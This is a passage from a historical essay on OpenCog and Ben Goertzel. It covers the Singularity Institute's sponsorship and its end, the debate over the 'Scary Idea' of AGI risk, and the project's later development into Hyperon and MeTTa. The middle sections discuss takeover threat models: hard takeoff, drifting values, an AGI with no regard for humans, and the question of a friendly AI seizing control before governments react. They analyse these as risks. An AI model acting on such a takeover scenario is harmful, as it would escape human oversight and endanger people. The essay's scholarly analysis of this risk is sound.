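Hibbard also thought that many readers would find more mistakes. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, and cited an argument between Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions, not what it would achieve. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry its intentions in physical hardware, so guaranteeing the intentions requires guaranteeing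 the hardware. Without a proof, he thought, the next best protection was to let as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. If there were a proof, outsiders could check it and confirm that the design met its conditions.

Hibbard acknowledged that malicious or incompetent people could use the published design too. He argued that competent and well-meaning people would have to stay ahead of them, with resources from democratic governments. This plan depended on having enough time. He expected gradual progress up to human level, then years or even decades before any explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world.

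The argument about corruption is the stronger one, because it holds even if few people read the code. Error-checking requires readers with skill and time, and OpenCog had few. A developers' workshop in October 2008 drew 30 people, and the organisers credited some of that turnout to a larger conference nearby. Also, if readers find a dangerous flaw in a capable system, the developers can correct their own copy but can't recall everyone else's. That mattered little in 2008, when OpenCog was far from dangerous, but it is a serious problem for a project that planned to stay open all the way to AGI.

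Hibbard, a critic of the institute's politics, accused Yudkowsky of contempt for public opinion and asked whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. But he saw the institute's sponsorship of OpenCog as a hopeful sign of change.

### How the support ended

Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the relationship had "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and Goertzel later gave up his title because he was not directing any research there. He still held it in October 2009, when he spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit. He stayed on as an adviser and described the arrangement as ordinary for a small organisation. He also thanked the institute for getting OpenCog started.

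The institute does not seem to have formally explained the episode, but one of its members wrote about it in online discussions. According to this member, Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed the institute's ideas, and it was Emerson who had decided to fund his project. The same circle had also hoped that OpenCog would win over donors who would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and that having a professor as director of research would make up for Yudkowsky's lack of academic credentials, but neither had made any difference.

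A change of strategy probably mattered as well. Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011 and asked for a list of everything it was doing, which did not include OpenCog. Asked why the institute had no patents or commercial products, the staff said that spreading knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission of seeing friendly AI built before unfriendly AI, though they were still debating the point among themselves. This is not direct evidence of why the support faded, because they did not mention OpenCog and were speaking well after the fact. But an organisation that held this view could hardly have kept funding open-source AGI.

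### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay after readers of his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared building AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments the institute's "Scary Idea", which held that moving towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, would very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could kill everyone but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely.

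He said he had never found a clear argument for the idea, so he assembled one from four premises, written in his own words rather than the institute's.

Goertzel first considered the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. He found this reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from crushing others. However, programmers do not pick minds at random, so the claim shows that friendliness takes deliberate effort but not how often people who make that effort will fail.

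In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, began a written debate with Goertzel that again raised the question of whether intelligence brings good values. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel conceded that his own definition of intelligence did not specify which goals a system has, so an AI that turned every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could count as intelligent. But he felt that this was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by Goertzel's goals, and that an AI with that goal would be acting intelligently by pursuing it. Muehlhauser had the better argument, since Goertzel gave no reason why an AI would share his intuition.

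Another premise is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift towards values that have no place for people. Goertzel thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. But all of those forms arose in human brains, so they are weak evidence of what a very different mind would do with an approximate copy. The disagreement is mostly about evidence, but partly about what counts as a loss. Goertzel expected human values to keep changing together with AGI, and hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing".

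The argument also depends on a hard takeoff, in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent before people can stop it. Goertzel thought this possible but would not estimate its probability. He considered it very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, though in 2010 neither side had much evidence.

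The last premise is that a hard takeoff from anything but a provably friendly design will very likely produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist. Goertzel said he didn't know whether this was true, and suspected that the answer depended on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

As Goertzel framed it, the argument has two steps that are each only probable, that there will be a hard takeoff and that it will end badly. If each has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. That is well short of "highly likely", so he had good grounds for rejecting the idea as he had worded it. But this does not show that the work is safe enough to do, because a 49% chance of extinction would be a decisive reason not to proceed, and for many people a 5% chance would be too.

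Goertzel also argued that provable safety was out of reach. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal, and he thought an AGI would learn human values best by living among people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any practical system would be somewhat unpredictable. These are strong objections to the institute's research plan, but they don't make unproven AGI any less dangerous. If the institute was right about the danger, the lack of a feasible proof was a further reason to wait.

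Early in their 2012 debate, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed how to reason with so little direct evidence. Muehlhauser wanted to rely on logic, probability theory and decision theory, corrected for known human biases. Goertzel objected that the mathematical case for probability as the one right way to handle uncertainty assumes unlimited computing power. One of its axioms requires every route to a conclusion to give the same estimate, which no real mind can ensure. His own PLN cannot, since its deduction rule can disagree with direct evidence. Muehlhauser answered that probability theory is an ideal which finite minds can approximate, and that science succeeds because it comes closer to that ideal than faith or tradition. Neither position gives a probability of disaster, but Goertzel's leaves more room for experiment and judgement, while Muehlhauser's leaves more room for drawing conclusions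 before any experiments have been done.

Despite the quarrel of 2010, Muehlhauser listed several points on which he and Goertzel agreed. Both thought that AGI was likely within the century, that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, that a good outcome would take careful effort, and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They still disagreed, largely about how much risk was acceptable. Goertzel measured the harm of delay by the deaths that AGI might prevent. He told the reader who had accused him of risking a Holocaust that avoiding beneficial AGI out of speculative fear amounted to "killing my grandma". He also worried more about malicious people using early AGI than about a hard takeoff, and hoped that AGI would protect humanity from other dangerous technologies.

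Goertzel proposed to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Humanity would then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He was accepting some early risk in exchange for better knowledge later, which is sensible if early systems stay weak enough to study. The strictest believers in the Scary Idea objected to even starting, because if an early system could become powerful without warning, an experiment meant to measure the danger could cause the disaster.

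## OpenCog after the Singularity Institute, 2010–2026

In October 2010, the month he attacked the Scary Idea, Goertzel also worked out what it would cost to build CogPrime. He estimated that Novamente and OpenCog had implemented about 40% of the design, depending on how it was measured. He did not think this amounted to 40% of a mind, partly because, apart from the core infrastructure, the programmers had mostly built what Novamente's commercial projects needed.

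### The price of an AGI toddler

Goertzel wanted 33 people for five years, including ten to program the AI, five to make OpenCog run efficiently on networks of machines, and ten to work on robots and virtual worlds. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. He believed that this team could produce an "AGI toddler" for $25 million, a robot or virtual character that people could then teach and study. He said it might take seven or eight years, and thought that hiring mostly outside the United States could cut the cost to $10 million.

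Goertzel expected funding for only a handful of people for two years. If a handful means five, the full-time team would supply 10 person-years of work, against 165 in the plan. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were also using OpenCog to control robots, and Novamente could pay for small improvements through its contracts. The Hong Kong government and Hong Kong Polytechnic University supported OpenCog too, but nobody appears to have published a total for its income after 2010.

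Another backer was the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who went to jail in 2008 for soliciting prostitution from a minor. Coda Story reported in April 2026 that Goertzel had received $100,000 from the foundation in 2001, seven years before OpenCog began, and that he kept asking Epstein for more until at least 2013. A 2019 Fast Company article is part of the evidence that the foundation supported OpenCog itself. In November 2013 the foundation issued a press release about its backing for "free thinking robots". In 2019 Goertzel told the New York Times that the reports about Epstein were disturbing and went well beyond what he had believed.

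The forecast is hard to test, because it assumed a budget and a full-time team that the project does not seem to have had afterwards. But Goertzel also wrote in 2010 that OpenCog was already capable of supporting the work. Ten years later, several of its developers found it so slow and awkward to use that they began again almost from scratch. His budget did include programmers to make it faster, so with the extra money the project might have found the problem sooner, but it probably would not have reached toddler-level intelligence in five years.

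### Sophia and SingularityNET

OpenCog's best-known use was in robots. In 2013 it began supplying software to Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia, and Goertzel became the company's chief scientist. CNBC reported in 2018 that Sophia ran on scripting software, a chat system and OpenCog. The scripts supplied prewritten lines, the chat system handled conversation, and OpenCog was meant for general reasoning. Developers also used an OpenCog module called OpenPsi to model the robots' emotions.

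Audiences could not tell which of these programs produced a particular remark, so Sophia's public appearances are poor evidence of what OpenCog could do. Critics objected to how Hanson Robotics presented the robot, including a claim that Sophia was "basically alive". Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the project "complete bullshit".

In 2017 OpenCog became a founding member of SingularityNET, an open market for AI programs that runs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers with no central owner. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and a company called TrueAGI, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. Since the 1990s he had wanted control of early AGI to be decentralised, so that no single organisation with narrow goals would control it. The blockchain connects programs and lets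 them run on many owners' machines, and OpenCog is supposed to supply the thinking. SingularityNET gave OpenCog a new sponsor, but one with limited funds. In 2023 Goertzel joked that his AGI work would be far better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin.

### Why the developers started again

The new version is called Hyperon, after a type of subatomic particle, and its developers now call the old one OpenCog Classic. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the redesign to problems of scale and ease of use. The problem of scale became obvious when Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep learning library, so that neural networks and symbolic reasoning could work on the same task. The combination ran inefficiently because OpenCog was considerably slower than the neural network software, especially when that software ran on graphics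 chips.

The developers also wanted a cleaner way to program the system. Linas Vepstas had written a pattern matcher for OpenCog Classic, which searched the AtomSpace for structures of a given shape. It gradually gained so many other functions that it became a programming system itself, able to change the AtomSpace during a search. The Hyperon team considered this design reasonable but chose to separate searching from programming. Hyperon's matcher only finds structures, and programs written in a language built around the matcher specify what to do with them.

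Goertzel gave a mathematical reason. When the pandemic stopped his business travel in 2020, he returned to some old theory and convinced himself that reasoning, evolutionary learning and attention allocation could all be approximated by two kinds of operation on a network. Folding combines the parts of a structure into a result, and unfolding grows a structure from a starting point. If he is right, making these operations faster will speed up all of CogPrime's main processes. That would improve efficiency, but it leaves open whether the processes would produce a mind when run together, which Webmind's engineers never got to test.

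At the end of 2021, only part of the OpenCog community was working on Hyperon, and the old code was still in practical use, according to *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021).

### How MeTTa works

Hyperon's language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. Goertzel had long believed that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because some had looked up after 30 years to find that they had spent their careers on the language and not on AGI. He made an exception because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed. Potapov's reason was that a system cannot reason about its own procedures if they are written in Python, since to the system that code is not knowledge. In Hyperon, a MeTTa program is a set of expressions in the AtomSpace, alongside the facts it works on. A short program shows how this looks:

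```
(Fact (Bird Tweety))
(Rule (Bird $x) (Animal $x))
! (match &self (, (Rule $if $then) (Fact $if)) (Inferred $then))
```

The first two lines store the fact that Tweety is a bird and the rule that any bird is an animal. Words that begin with a dollar sign are variables. The exclamation mark makes the interpreter evaluate the third line at once, and `&self` makes it search the store that holds the program. Because of the comma, it looks for two entries together, a rule and a fact that fits the rule's condition. The interpreter finds that `(Bird $x)` fits `(Bird Tweety)` if `$x` stands for Tweety, substitutes Tweety for `$x` in the rule's conclusion, and returns `(Inferred (Animal Tweety))`.

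Programmers have written deductions like this in logic languages such as Prolog for decades. MeTTa combines them with functions and database queries, and lets a program add or remove expressions in the store, including its own rules. The example has no probabilities, but a programmer could write PLN's formulas in MeTTa too.

Hyperon's store is still a network of nodes and links, and links can still connect other links. The old AtomSpace could also hold rules and small programs, in a notation called Atomese, but programmers had to build their queries by hand. In Hyperon the same syntax serves for queries, facts and programs. Both the query and the stored entry may contain variables, as in the example, where `$if` is in the query and `$x` is in the rule. The team considered existing graph databases but found none that could do this. Types, the labels that keep a program from adding a number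 to a name, are now ordinary expressions, so a program can define new ones while it runs.

This flexibility makes mistakes easy. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, describes a programmer who had used a comma to mean a pair. The programmer's code broke when the team later gave the comma its present meaning in searches. Vandervorst thinks large MeTTa programs will need much better editing tools and some way to prevent such clashes.

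Neural networks stay outside the store. A special kind of expression, called a grounded atom, can wrap software written in another language, from simple arithmetic to a complete neural network. A MeTTa program can run the network and reason about its output, but it cannot inspect the network as it can inspect a rule. Goertzel goes further in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he proposes translating a language model's text into logic, letting OpenCog draw conclusions from it, translating these back into English and using them to retrain the model. Both translations would have to be accurate, or the model would learn from the translator's errors.

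### What runs in 2026

At the Web Summit in Lisbon on 13 November 2025, the ASI Alliance, a partnership that includes SingularityNET, announced Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 and released it with a test network for a new blockchain. IT Brief UK quoted Goertzel describing the framework as a place to experiment with neural networks, logic systems, evolutionary learning and "whatever else their imagination cooks up".

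Version 0.2.10 of the public Python package for OpenCog Hyperon dates from 11 February 2026 and was still the latest in late October. The package installs on Windows, macOS and Linux and runs MeTTa programs, but its developers describe it as "pre-alpha". In *About Hyperon Experimental*, a note on the developers' forum, they say they wrote the standard interpreter for experiments and prototypes.

That interpreter is slow, and Patrick Hammer made a faster alternative, PeTTa, which translates MeTTa into Prolog. He finished it with help from SingularityNET's team, apparently in January 2026. Hammer reports in *MeTTa language transpiler* that PeTTa runs at least 500 times as fast on average, and he promised to publish reproducible benchmarks. Much of the gain probably comes from the standard interpreter's slowness, since Hammer points out that it lacks most of the usual optimisations, while developers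 have spent decades optimising Prolog. The result recalls the 2001 recoding of Webmind's central processes in C.

A third program, MORK, is meant to solve the problem of scale by giving Hyperon a much faster store. Its goals, according to *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, include handling more than a billion atoms on one powerful workstation and speeding up some tasks thousands or even millions of times. These are targets, but programmers can already build and run a command-line version, and Hammer lists MORK among the stores that PeTTa can use.

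All these figures measure speed or size, not how well Hyperon learns or whether its processes help one another. PLN, MOSES and the attention system are also due to be rewritten in MeTTa, so the work extends well beyond the store.

### Who uses OpenCog

The claim that more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, use OpenCog comes from a VentureBeat article by Stewart Rogers, published on 7 December 2017. The article was about SingularityNET's sale of digital tokens, and the sellers stood to gain if the technology looked popular. Nobody appears to have published a list of the companies or explained what they did with the software. The figure could well be right if a firm that once tried MOSES on its data counts as a user. Even so, it would not show that fifty companies were running anything like CogPrime, and it is too old to apply to Hyperon.

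In February 2025, more than three years after the developers set up Hyperon's main code repository, ecosyste.ms recorded 163 stars (a kind of public bookmark) and 59 forks (copies that programmers make to change the code). These counts exclude people who use the software without starring or forking it, but they are low for something intended as a shared platform for a whole field. The licence is not the obstacle, since Hyperon's repository uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets companies put the code into proprietary products. Hart had chosen the stricter Affero licence for OpenCog in 2008.

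In one clear case of practical use, Hammer and Peter Isaev run mobile robots with PeTTa at Life-like AI. Their reasoning software derives from Pei Wang's system, NARS, so their work again combines ideas that Wang and Goertzel had brought together at Webmind. But Hammer wrote PeTTa, and TrueAGI hosts its code, so this is hardly adoption by outsiders.

OpenCog has had more success as a design that researchers discuss. Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller published their long account of CogPrime, the two-volume *Engineering General Intelligence*, in 2014. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a working paper on how to compare AGI designs, cites both volumes alongside work on Soar and other long-running architectures. Wang also includes OpenCog among the field's representative projects. These citations show that the design is well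 known, but they don't show whether other teams build on its code.

### Open code and open weights

When OpenCog began, anyone who wanted an open path to AGI had few options. By 2026, most people who spoke of open AI meant language models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, explains the commercial appeal of open weights. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high in July that its Chinese maker, Moonshot AI, stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Releasing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines.

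In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The real gaps could be longer, because laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models.

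Hyperon has no place on this scale, because it is a framework for building AI systems and doesn't come with a trained model. It is more open than Kimi in one respect, since a programmer can read and change any rule in an AtomSpace, while nobody can read a model's weights that way. Hibbard had argued in 2008 that the public should be able to see the design of a powerful AI, and open weights only partly meet that demand. But open weights offer far more than OpenCog does to someone who wants a capable system to use or modify today.

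There is no good evidence that OpenCog influenced the companies that release these models. But by their own account, Goertzel and colleagues learned from language models that enormous scale can transform a method's abilities, and they hope scale will help logic and evolutionary learning as it helped neural networks.

### Are language models enough?

The Hyperon team argued in 2023 that language models alone would not lead to human-level AGI. It thought these models seemed general because their training data covered almost everything people ordinarily do, but that they generalised only a little beyond that data. The team therefore expected them to have trouble with long chains of reasoning, such as those in scientific research or proofs of important theorems, and to produce derivative art. Potapov added that the real world is richer than any description in words. He also doubted that connecting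 a knowledge store to an already trained language model through prompts would be enough. He preferred a system controlled by explicit knowledge and reasoning, with neural networks used as specialised skills.

Much of this is out of date, including the point about theorems. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which the AGI Society collected, count especially against the claim about generalisation, because the test's environments are unfamiliar. A defender of Hyperon could fairly answer that Astra did much better when the test software preserved its reasoning between requests, which shows how much a model gains from memory. But keeping a record of earlier reasoning is a small addition compared with PLN, MOSES and an artificial economy of attention. Potapov's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, since these environments are simulated puzzles.

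*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) gives some support for combining the two approaches. It describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic program built for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either system alone. AlexNot has no connection with OpenCog, and both scores are well below Astra's on the later test, so the experiment mainly shows that symbolic methods can improve results at little cost when computing power is scarce. The Hyperon team could test its own argument similarly, by giving a strong language model the same tasks with and without the AtomSpace and its reasoning rules.
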